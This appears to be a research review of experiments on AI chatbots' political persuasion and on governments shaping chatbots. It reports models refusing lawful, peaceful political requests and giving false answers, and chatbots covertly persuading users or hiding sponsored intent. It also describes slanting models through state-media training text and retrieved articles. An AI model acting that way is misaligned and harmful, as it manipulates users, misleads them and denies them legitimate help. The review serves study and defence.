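The fourth experiment measured donations rather than survey answers, which people can change without giving up any money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either effect. Linch objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may reveal little about larger donations.

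*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Chatbots tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. Signing meant entering a name and email address and agreeing to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. People who gave up halfway did not count as having signed.

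Talking to a chatbot for about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation about a neutral topic. In the first experiment, people also gave the organisation about 8 pence more of a bonus that ranged from 50 pence to £4. They were 11.3 points more likely to let the organisation keep money they had raised rather than move it to another charity. The chatbots also made people do slightly more of a tedious clicking task that earned money for the cause, but that effect depended heavily on one petition about child poverty.

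Akbulut and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern. On public policy, people who had talked to a chatbot were more willing to sign a petition than people who had read one-sided information cards, but not significantly more willing to donate. In their conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues also found a gap between what people believed and what they would post. Signing a petition for trees or disabled children is safe and socially approved, so people are probably easier to persuade to do that than to do most political acts.

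### Changing minds and mobilising supporters

The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first petition experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither is distinguishable from zero, but 15 and 8 are small numbers for estimating a correlation, so Hackenburg and colleagues could have missed a moderate one.

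Of the strategies compared, giving facts about the issue was among the best at raising support for a petition but the worst at getting people to sign it. It still raised signing by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan exactly when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6. A chatbot that could choose freely among all the strategies raised it most, by 23.7 points. Facts may work better when they are about what the action will achieve. The chatbot that raised more money than the canvassers had instructions to explain what individual donations accomplish.

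Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the increase in signing was concentrated among those who had. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but they checked that the difference was not simply because supporters' opinions had no room to rise. This pattern matches a familiar distinction in political science between persuasion, which changes what people think, and mobilisation, which gets people who already agree to act.

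Mobilising supporters may be more useful to a regime than changing opinions. Suppose 60 of every 100 people support the government, but only 6 of them would sign a public declaration of loyalty. A chatbot that persuades one in ten of the other 54 supporters to sign almost doubles the number of signatures without changing anyone's opinion. It could also persuade supporters to vote, report a neighbour or attack critics online. A survey of political opinions would not detect these changes in behaviour. The Turkish government's videos mobilised supporters in this way, making them more willing to post on its behalf.

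An opposition could use the same tool on its own sympathisers, but the risks of acting are different. In Britain, signing a petition is safe whichever side it supports. In a dictatorship, signing for the government is safe and may even bring benefits, while signing against it may lead to losing a job or going to prison. A seven-minute conversation is much less likely to overcome that fear than the mild reluctance of a British survey participant. A chatbot is therefore likely to mobilise more people for the ruler than against him, even if it argues equally well for both. The experiments tested only easy acts, so it is unknown how far their results extend to dangerous or violent ones, such as joining a militia.

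### Warnings that reduce persuasion

Telling people that a message comes from an AI does not seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments for policies such as paying student athletes. The arguments raised support by 9.7 points on average. Their effect did not differ significantly between readers told the author was an AI, readers told it was a human expert, and readers told nothing, although nearly everyone believed the labels.

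Knowing that they are talking to an AI may even lower people's guard. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports experiments in which an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people assume that an AI cannot change its position, so they see little point in arguing with it. The topics included whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people may argue harder about politics.

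Two other warnings did reduce persuasion. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed against their own party's views. Others also read about OpenAI head Sam Altman's political ties to the opposing party and saw a photograph of him with one of its leaders.

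The stronger warning reduced the change in belief by 28 percent and the milder one by 23 percent. The share of people who completely abandoned their original belief fell from 34.4 percent without a warning to 22.1 percent with the stronger one. Participants who saw the stronger warning also wrote and argued more, so the warning seems to have restored the resistance that Tomaino found missing. A note that AI systems may be biased in general, despite their developers' efforts, had no effect.

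A different general warning worked better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people in a short paragraph that someone can instruct a language model to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in opinion by 48 percent (interval 37 to 59 percent). Adding which side the chatbot would argue for made no clear difference. People's overall trust in AI did not fall significantly.

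The warning clearly works, but one half may be an optimistic estimate of its effect. That figure partly reflects Orchinik and Rand's choice to average the percentage reductions across topics. When they averaged the reductions in points instead, the warning removed 2.1 points. That is about a quarter of the 8.4 points by which opinions moved on average in the group without a warning, though the two averages weight the topics differently.

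The two general warnings probably had different results because only Orchinik and Rand's mentioned a motive. People may forgive a chatbot for accidental errors that its makers are trying to fix, but become more careful when they learn that somebody may have instructed it to persuade them. No experiment has compared the two wordings directly.

### Warnings where the state controls schools and media

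The bias warning depends on political competition. American politicians of both parties have reasons to warn their supporters that a chatbot is against them, and they can reach those supporters. In a one-party state, almost everyone who could give such a warning to the whole country works for the government.

The warning also works only on people who object to the bias. Putin's supporters know that state television favours the government and trust it anyway, so telling them the same about a state chatbot would probably achieve little. Firm opponents will already suspect the chatbot. The warning would therefore probably matter most to people who have doubts about the regime but don't firmly oppose it. People with doubts were also the most affected when Russians learned to watch the news more carefully.

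A government could use the same warning to make accurate information from foreign chatbots less convincing. DiGiuseppe and Robison had told ChatGPT to be truthful, so their warning made people hold on to beliefs that most economists consider mistaken. Schools and state television could teach citizens that foreign chatbots are biased against their country.

The literacy warning is easier to spread because it criticises no party or government. A teacher could include it in a computing lesson, and an emigrant could send it to relatives at home. But in the experiments, people read it immediately before the conversation. A government would not show the warning in its own chatbot, and a lesson heard months earlier may have much less effect.

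Warnings also seem to work partly by getting people to argue back, which is risky if the state may be reading the conversation. Some people might disagree silently and remain unconvinced, while others might avoid thinking about objections they are afraid to type. All of these experiments on warnings took place in the United States. Akbulut and colleagues compared India, Britain and the United States and found that results in India nearly always differed from those in the other two countries, so it is uncertain how much warnings would protect people in Russia or China, if at all.

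## AI persuasion outside the paid survey

In a survey experiment, researchers choose the subject that participants discuss, but in everyday life people decide what to ask a chatbot and may never mention politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports the first long test under everyday conditions.

The preregistered experiment randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without telling them. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

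Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, or 21 percentage points on the same question. The effect of the open conversation is about as large as those in survey experiments, so unusual stubbornness among these people does not explain why the covert chatbot failed.

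The covert effect may well be zero. If the groups were of equal size and everyone stayed to the end, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be about 0.09 SD. Adjusting for people's earlier answers might reduce it to 0.05 SD. The experiment rules out a covert effect near 0.36 SD, but probably not one of 0.08 SD, which is close to the smaller effects of China's politics textbooks.

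Timing exaggerates the contrast somewhat. The open conversation came after the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade than the effect of a covert argument made in the first week. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would fall to about 0.14 SD, still four times the covert effect.

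Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a good argument about chatbots that people use for their own purposes, but it applies less well to a campaign that contacts voters itself or a government that can make people take part.

### Rare conversations or weak arguments

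The covert chatbot may have failed because the policy seldom came up, or because its arguments were weak when it did. If discussing the policy moved people as much as the open conversation did, the average effect of 0.034 SD would mean that only about one user in ten discussed it. If every user discussed it, the covert arguments were about a tenth as effective as the open ones.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing people who brought up the policy with the covert chatbot to people who brought it up with the unmodified one. That comparison would be fair as long as the covert chatbot did not affect who brought up the policy. Comparing covert chatbot users who brought it up with those who didn't would be misleading, because people who ask about economic policy probably differ from people who don't.

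Other experiments suggest that AI can change people's beliefs without hiding its intent to persuade. In *Just the Facts* (2026), chatbots talked to people about conspiracy theories they believed. A chatbot that supplied facts and counterarguments without being instructed to persuade lowered belief by 11.6 points on average. When researchers told participants that the AI would try to persuade them, belief fell by 9.1 points. Neither drop was clearly different from the one produced by the standard chatbot. Only a chatbot barred from using evidence and reasoned counterarguments did much worse.

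*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 British participants, found that disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion. This is compatible with the result of the conspiracy study, which could have missed a reduction of several points. A chatbot that hides its purpose should therefore persuade at least as well as one that announces it, if both make the same arguments.

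But a chatbot that has to hide its purpose may not make the same arguments. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested this with a shopping assistant that promoted sponsored products. About 61 percent of participants chose a sponsored product when the chatbot could persuade however it liked. The figure was 55.5 percent when the researchers labelled the sponsored products and warned participants about the promotion, a difference that could be due to chance. It fell to 40.7 percent when they told the chatbot to conceal its intent. The chatbot presumably held back because pushing a product hard would have made its purpose obvious.

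Some people would have chosen a sponsored product without any persuasion, so concealment removed more than a third of the chatbot's influence. It would have to remove about nine-tenths to explain Kalla's result by itself. That seems unlikely, though shopping is a poor guide to politics. Few people have much reason to discuss one particular economic policy with a chatbot in any eight-week period, so the rarity of such conversations probably explains a good part of the result.

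The covert chatbot also always argued against what the person already believed. The experiment therefore did not test whether a chatbot can reassure people who already agree or get them to act, which a ruler with many supporters would often want to do.

### The price of attention

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks the difficulty of getting people's attention will limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he calls persuasiveness the easy part and says that getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view that person already holds is harder still. In Zaller's terms, survey experiments measure whether people accept a chatbot's arguments once they have received them.

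Hackenburg and colleagues cite a paper titled *For digital mass persuasion, exposure matters more than persuasiveness*. The claim in the title makes sense arithmetically, because audience sizes vary far more than persuasive effects do. A very good advertisement may be two or three times as persuasive as an average one, while a popular programme may have ten thousand times the audience of an obscure account. A persuader with a small audience therefore usually gains more by finding a larger one than by improving the message.

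In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of exposing people to chatbot persuasion. Their first experiment had 5,150 participants, according to PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* Some watched a three-minute video in which a teacher gave personal reasons for supporting a pro-immigration policy. Others discussed the policy with a chatbot that either posed as a human or said it was an AI. The researchers questioned participants immediately and again five weeks later. They concluded that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements once people were exposed to them.

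They then estimated the cost of persuading voters in a real campaign. Simon reports that it was $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. A $5 million budget would therefore persuade 67,000 to 104,000 people with chatbots and 50,000 with traditional methods. The ratio between the two costs is more reliable than the dollar amounts, since other researchers estimate that a vote usually costs $200.

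Cheap computing does not make persuasion nearly free, because a campaign also has to pay to attract voters to its chatbot. Suppose it spends $3 on advertising for each voter who agrees to talk, and one in 20 of those voters changes sides. Each persuaded voter then costs $60, even if the conversations cost nothing. Making the chatbot twice as persuasive would halve that cost, and so would attracting voters for $1.50 each. As the campaign expands, it will probably run short of people willing to talk, so each additional one will cost more to attract.

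People may also object to the approach itself. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out that most research on AI persuasion requires participants to receive the message without asking whether they consider it legitimate. In their experiment in the United States and Britain, they report penalties both for trying to persuade and for using AI. A campaign could lose some goodwill among voters who never hear its arguments.

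*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the tactics of undisclosed AI accounts in a Reddit field experiment that the researchers running it had to discontinue. The accounts posted in a forum where users invite strangers to change their minds, so getting users' attention was not a problem. But such users are rare, and they are probably more open to persuasion than most voters.

### AI on the telephone

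A campaign can telephone voters instead of waiting for them to start a conversation. Researchers at Brigham Young University and Purdue University tested AI calls with about 4,300 American adults in a study published by the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, GPT-4o spoke to each person for two or three minutes about either defence spending or aid to the poor. It asked for the person's opinion and then gave several arguments for the opposite view.

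The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether a male or female voice is more persuasive. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the research lab's summary, explains that men and women who argue about politics usually differ in what they say as well as how they sound. The researchers gave every AI caller the same instructions and randomly varied the voice so they could test the effect of the voice alone. They used 14 synthetic voices and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between the male and female ones.

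On average, people's answers moved towards the AI's position, more on defence than on aid to the poor. This overall shift is weaker evidence than the comparison of voices, because everyone received a persuasive call. The researchers could only compare people's answers before and after the call, and some participants may have changed their answers because they could tell what the study was about.

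The study was only partly outside the survey setting. People spoke on the telephone, as they would with a real campaign caller. But they had joined a study, knew beforehand that they would talk to an AI, and answered questions about their views before and after the call. An ordinary campaign has to call people who have not agreed to talk, and many of them will not pick up or will hang up within seconds. The experiment does not measure how many would stay on the line.

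A two- or three-minute call also leaves an AI little time to supply facts, which seem to be its main strength in text. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that when OpenAI tested an earlier version of the model on more than 3,800 participants, its voice conversations had 65 percent of the effect of conversations with humans. When OpenAI asked about opinions again a week later, the effect was only 0.8 percent. Current models argue much better, but that does not guarantee that the change in opinion will last.

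### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI widely before the November 2026 congressional elections, mostly to make advertisements. Tadepalli cites a count of at least $187 million spent on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 percent of it by Republicans. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites an earlier count of at least $80 million. This money probably went largely to airtime that campaigns would have bought anyway. AI-generated advertisements are still of ordinary length and can't respond to the viewer, so there is little reason to expect them to persuade as well as a chatbot does.

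Some campaigns also used chatbots to exchange texts with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that these chatbots work from material the campaign has approved and can hold thousands of conversations in a day. They record what voters care about, and some also try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used them despite being "personally pretty against AI", and told CBS News that they were another way to make voters feel heard.

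In one campaign that Tadepalli describes, the difficulty was getting voters to answer the chatbot. Only 1.7 percent of those targeted replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters targeted, that is 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. People who reply to a political text are also unlikely to be typical voters. Many may already support the candidate, and others may only want to complain.

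One campaign's reply rate may not be typical, and texts that most people ignore can still be worth sending if each one costs very little. The replies may also be useful for purposes other than persuasion. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that campaigns use what voters tell the bots about their concerns to plan later messages. Others in the political texting business told NPR that texts are a limited and annoying tool and that AI will not improve them.

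Far more voters went to a chatbot on their own. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) reports a September 2026 survey by Qlik, a data company, in which 11 percent of registered voters said they had used AI chatbots for election information. These voters gave chatbots the attention that campaigns struggle to get, but they mostly used general-purpose chatbots that no candidate controlled. A campaign cannot simply instruct ChatGPT to argue for its candidate, although the company that runs a chatbot can decide how it answers.

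### From one conversation to a national vote

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much persuasive chatbots could affect a national vote. The estimate is reach multiplied by effect and persistence, assuming that only one side has a chatbot.

This estimate uses an effect of 2.1 points, the amount by which a pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of Americans intending to vote for Kamala Harris in 2024. It assumes that each voter has a single conversation, one month before the election. Vargiu and Nai reported that about a third of the American effect remained after a month.

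| Who has the conversation | Share of voters | Immediate effect (points) | Share that lasts | Shift in the vote (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who reply, if a campaign texts every voter | 1.7% | 2.1 | One-third | 0.01 |
| People who ask chatbots about the election | 11% | 2.1 | One-third | 0.08 |
| The same people, with an effect as large as in Canada or Poland | 11% | 5 | One-third | 0.18 |
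| Every voter | 100% | 2.1 | One-third | 0.70 |

If 150 million people vote, a shift of 0.08 points is about 115,000 votes. Spread across a country, that would decide only a very close election, though the gap between two candidates would change by twice that if all the converts came from the rival. The estimate for Canada and Poland is also generous, because it counts all movement on a 0 to 100 preference scale as votes.

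Advertising can shift the vote as much as chatbots with a weaker message because it reaches more people. Vargiu and Nai consider an effect of less than 1 point on vote choice realistic for political advertising. If 80 percent of voters saw advertisements that moved them by 0.7 points, and a third of that effect lasted, the vote would shift by 0.19 points. That is more than twice the effect of chatbots that reached 11 percent of voters, even though each conversation was three times as persuasive as an advertisement.

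The effect of covert persuasion by a popular chatbot has to be calculated differently, because Kalla's average for covert persuasion already includes people who never raised the subject. That average was about a tenth of the open conversation's effect. If the same ratio held for votes, the covert effect would be about 0.2 points among the chatbot's users. A company that slanted a chatbot used by half of all voters would then shift the vote by 0.1 points, slightly more than an open campaign that tried to persuade everyone who asked a chatbot about the election. The true covert effect could easily be zero, but even a small effect per user would matter more in a product that nearly everyone uses.

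Repeated conversations could produce larger shifts than any of these, because a voter who consults the same chatbot every week until election day would have less time to forget its arguments. But the second or third conversation would probably add less than the first, and if both parties had chatbots, much of the effect would cancel out.

### What a polling error can show

Tadepalli uses the midterm results as evidence that AI messages changed few minds. Republicans bought most of the AI-generated advertising. Tadepalli argues that if it had worked, Republicans would have gained late support that the polls partly missed, and so done better than their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

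This is weak evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons. Pollsters may reach too few of one party's supporters or misjudge who will vote. The advertisements could have won Republicans half a point after the last polls and still left the same four-point error, if the polls would otherwise have underestimated Democrats by 4.5 points. An effect of 0.1 or 0.2 points, which is closer to what the calculations above predict, would be even harder to find.

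Persuasion that happened before the last polls would not cause a polling error, because voters would have told pollsters their new preference. The Republicans' defeat also doesn't show that the advertisements failed. The party might have lost by more without them, and a party that expects to lose may spend more on anything that could help. At most, the results are evidence against a very large effect after the last polls, and no advertising experiment gives reason to expect one that large.

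A campaign could learn much more by running an experiment with its own text-message chatbot. It could wait until a voter replied, then randomly assign the chatbot to discuss either the candidate or an unrelated subject, the same design Working America used when canvassing door to door. Randomizing whom to text would reveal little, because so few people reply that the rest would dilute any effect. For a margin of error of 2 points, the campaign would need about 9,000 people to reply and answer a later survey. With a reply rate of 1.7 percent, it would have to text at least half a million voters, which a large campaign can easily do.

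## Chatbots that repeat a government's line

A government can influence the chatbots that people already use, whereas a campaign has to get voters to talk to its own. AI companies train their models on web pages, so a government can change what models learn by filling the web with its own articles and removing its critics' articles. This can affect models built anywhere in the world. A government can also use the law to tell companies what their chatbots may say, but this mainly affects companies that it can punish.

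### Propaganda in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of how a government's control of the media affects chatbots through their training text. Five of the six are about China.

The researchers began with about 531,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from China's central government and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Party's study app. They searched the roughly 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset, for ones that shared much of the articles' wording. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, which suggests that the wording had spread widely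 across the Chinese internet.

The matching documents outnumbered pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because it counts copies of the state's text on any website but only pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers also searched for copies of Wikipedia's text, the ratio was 12 to 1.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of state media in their models' output. The researchers took 20-word phrases typical of the state's articles and gave the models the first ten words of each. Five commercial models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. Their training data therefore probably included the state's text.

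This does not show that the text changed the models' answers. To test that, the researchers took copies of Llama 2, an open model from Meta whose training data included very little Chinese, and trained each one further on one of three kinds of Chinese text: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or ordinary web pages. Then they asked each copy about China's leaders, institutions and political system.

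All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to the Chinese government, but scripted news had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80 percent of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country.

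This is the only one of the six studies in which researchers changed the training text, so it is the only direct evidence that such text causes more favourable answers. It can't show how large the effect is in commercial models, because the scripted articles came at the end of Llama's training, when text has more influence, and Llama had seen little other Chinese text that might have counteracted them.

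### Asking the same question in two languages

Models draw most heavily on text in the language of the question. If state media have influenced commercial models, the models' answers about China should therefore be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 had given to the same question in the two languages. The researchers translated the answers so that the assistants could not tell which was which. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. For other questions, the figure was 52.8 percent, about what chance would produce.

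The researchers also used AI models as judges, which let them test more chatbots. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 68.8 percent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus, with two OpenAI models in between. The fifth study found the same pattern with real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

The same model answered the same question in two languages, so the language must have caused the difference. The reason is less certain. People who write in Chinese might be more favourable to China even without censorship, and AI companies may have adjusted their models more thoroughly in English. The percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a model whose Chinese answers were always slightly more favourable would score 100 percent.

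The sixth study makes state control a more convincing explanation. It covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its national language, so each country's own media probably supply much of the text about its politics in that language. Waight and colleagues asked four models about each country in its own language and in English. The less free a country's press was, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable to its government than the English answer. The pattern appeared only for questions about the country itself, and did not reflect a general tendency towards favourable answers in certain languages.

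This is still a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, including how much their citizens publish online. But state control explains the results as a whole better than any of the alternatives.

The models in these studies were out of date by the time the paper appeared, so the researchers repeated their analyses on newer ones. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, their own account in Good Authority, reports that the findings held. GPT-5.5's answers showed the same relation to press freedom across 38 countries. The researchers have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models, but they expect governments to try in future.

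### Small languages and web searches

State media should influence chatbots most in languages with little other text. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages from the web pages that companies use to train models. They used an existing database to separate outlets under government editorial control from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. The table shows some of their results.

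| Language | State media's share of all web pages | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Turkish | 3.4% | 91.4% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The dataset contains only 166,000 Uyghur pages, and about 17,000 of them, or a tenth, come from controlled outlets. These may not all be Chinese propaganda, because since 2025 the database has also classed the American government's foreign broadcasters, including Radio Free Asia, as controlled.

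The figure for Chinese is much lower than the 1.64 percent that Waight and colleagues found, probably because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites. Most of the matches in Waight and colleagues' study were on other sites.

State media make up well under 1 percent of English web pages, but controlled outlets' share of those state media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest part of the rise to independent broadcasters starting to block the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. Governments that want an audience have no reason to block these programs, and they can gain influence over models by keeping their articles available while other publishers withdraw theirs.

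Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so state media can affect their answers even if the articles were not in the training data. Li and colleagues tested this with four older models and 720 questions about disputed territories such as Crimea. In one version, the models could retrieve only Russian state media when asked in Russian and only Ukrainian state media when asked in Ukrainian. The answers moved towards the claims of the country whose articles the model had retrieved. The effect was strongest with articles in English, which governments write mainly for foreigners.

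This test is harsher than an ordinary web search, which would usually find other sources too. When the models could retrieve state media from every country that claimed a territory, their answers were more consistent across languages but less accurate. However, Li and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with Wikipedia, which is a questionable standard for disputed borders.

A government could also publish articles mainly for AI systems to find. Researchers suspect that this is the purpose of Russia's Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin articles in dozens of languages but have few human readers. This tactic would probably work best in languages with few speakers and on obscure subjects, where the articles would have little competition. However, a government may not need to publish anything specially for AI systems. Chinese state text seems to have reached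 commercial models because the state had already repeated it so often to its own citizens.

### China's rules for chatbots

China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains how the government enforces these rules. Before a company launches a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, it must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. The regulator also audits how models answer politically sensitive questions, and companies that break the rules face penalties under several other laws.

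The Chinese government can also use the law to strengthen its influence over the text that models are trained on. The rules require companies to use lawful training data, and after a campaign in 2025 the regulator reported that one developer, Baichuan, had stopped using "questionable data sources".

By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. A more detailed national standard took effect that month. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). CSET wrote that an earlier draft of the standard was mainly about preventing content the Party finds objectionable, from pornography to criticism of its monopoly on power. CSET also doubts that the government can enforce the strictest requirements, because Chinese companies compete fiercely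 and update their models quickly.

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones, using versions from 2023 and early 2025. They asked 145 questions about Chinese politics, many of them about protests, dissidents and other subjects that the government censors. When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60 percent of them, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the American models refused more than 3 percent.

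Some Chinese models also gave false answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. Users may find a false answer harder to recognise as censorship than a refusal or a blocked website.

Training text alone is unlikely to explain the refusals. If it did, Chinese models should refuse far less often in English, but refusal rates differed much less between languages than between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two groups also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply less capable or more cautious about everything.

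Pan and Xu say they have not shown that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the 2023 rules, refused least, but it also came from a more academic background than the others. Frequent refusals alone are weak evidence of state control. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) finds that Russia's YandexGPT and the French company Mistral's model both decline to answer questions about political figures more often than most models do. Some of these refusals occur because the model does not know who the person is.

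### Refusing to help people organise

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used experiments to find out what triggers the refusals. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Some were about China, and others were the same requests with place names from a foreign democracy or an invented country. They also varied whether the request supported or opposed the government, and whether the user wanted to organise other people or only to express an opinion.

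The table shows how often four Chinese and four American models refused when the requests were in English.

| Type of request | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| About China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| About a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| About an invented country | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| To organise other people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| To express an opinion | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Kimi, one of the Chinese models, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the names to Chinese cities, it refused and directed the user to official channels.

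Chinese models refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government. They refused 53.7 percent of pro-government requests to organise people and 23.6 percent of requests to express a pro-government opinion. For requests that opposed the government, the figures were 65.7 and 41.7 percent. Organising a non-political activity raised refusals by only 8 points. This pattern resembles that of China's censors, who delete posts that might lead to collective action but allow much criticism.

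The models are stricter than the censors about criticism, however. They refused about four in ten requests that opposed the government without trying to organise anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked three of the models to classify such requests instead of helping with them, the models correctly labelled 95 percent as not trying to organise anyone. Companies may block too much because the regulator is more likely to punish them for allowing forbidden content than for blocking permitted content, but the researchers could not test this.

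When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, asking for help to organise people raised refusals by about as much as in English (29 points compared with 27). Mentioning China raised them by only about 20 points, rather than 62. But the models also avoided more requests without openly refusing them (23 percent, compared with 2 percent in English), often by suggesting official channels.

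These comparisons changed only the place or purpose of a request, so they are good evidence that both cause refusals. But they don't show why the models behave this way. The American models showed a weaker version of both patterns, although no Chinese regulator had approved them.

If people in China rely on such chatbots, the refusals may help the regime prevent coordinated opposition, even if nobody's opinion changes. Chatbots mobilised supporters well in the British petition experiments, but China's commercial chatbots often refuse to help government supporters organise. The Party may prefer this, since a crowd that gathers without its permission could later turn against it.

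### Who can use a foreign chatbot

China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and hundreds of millions of people there now use domestic chatbots. Some people still reach foreign ones, including a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whom OpenAI caught using ChatGPT to plan a propaganda campaign. But most people probably won't make the effort. When researchers gave students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet, nearly half never activated it.

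People might want a foreign chatbot more than foreign news, because they can use it for work and homework as well as politics. If a foreign chatbot were much better than China's own, many people might get around China's firewall to use it, as many did after China blocked Instagram in 2014. But China's models are too good for that to be likely. According to Pan and Xu, China joined the leaders in January 2025, when DeepSeek released a model that matched the best American ones. A government with weaker domestic models would have to choose between allowing foreign chatbots and denying its people a useful tool.

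Citizens who do reach an American chatbot will usually find that it answers more questions about their government, but that the government still has some influence on the answers. If they write in their own language, they may get an answer more favourable to the government than an English speaker would. American models also refuse some requests to criticise authoritarian rulers. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don’t Want* tested ten models, mostly American, by requesting political material such as protest flyers. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests to criticise governments that restrict speech, compared with 14 percent for governments that allow it.

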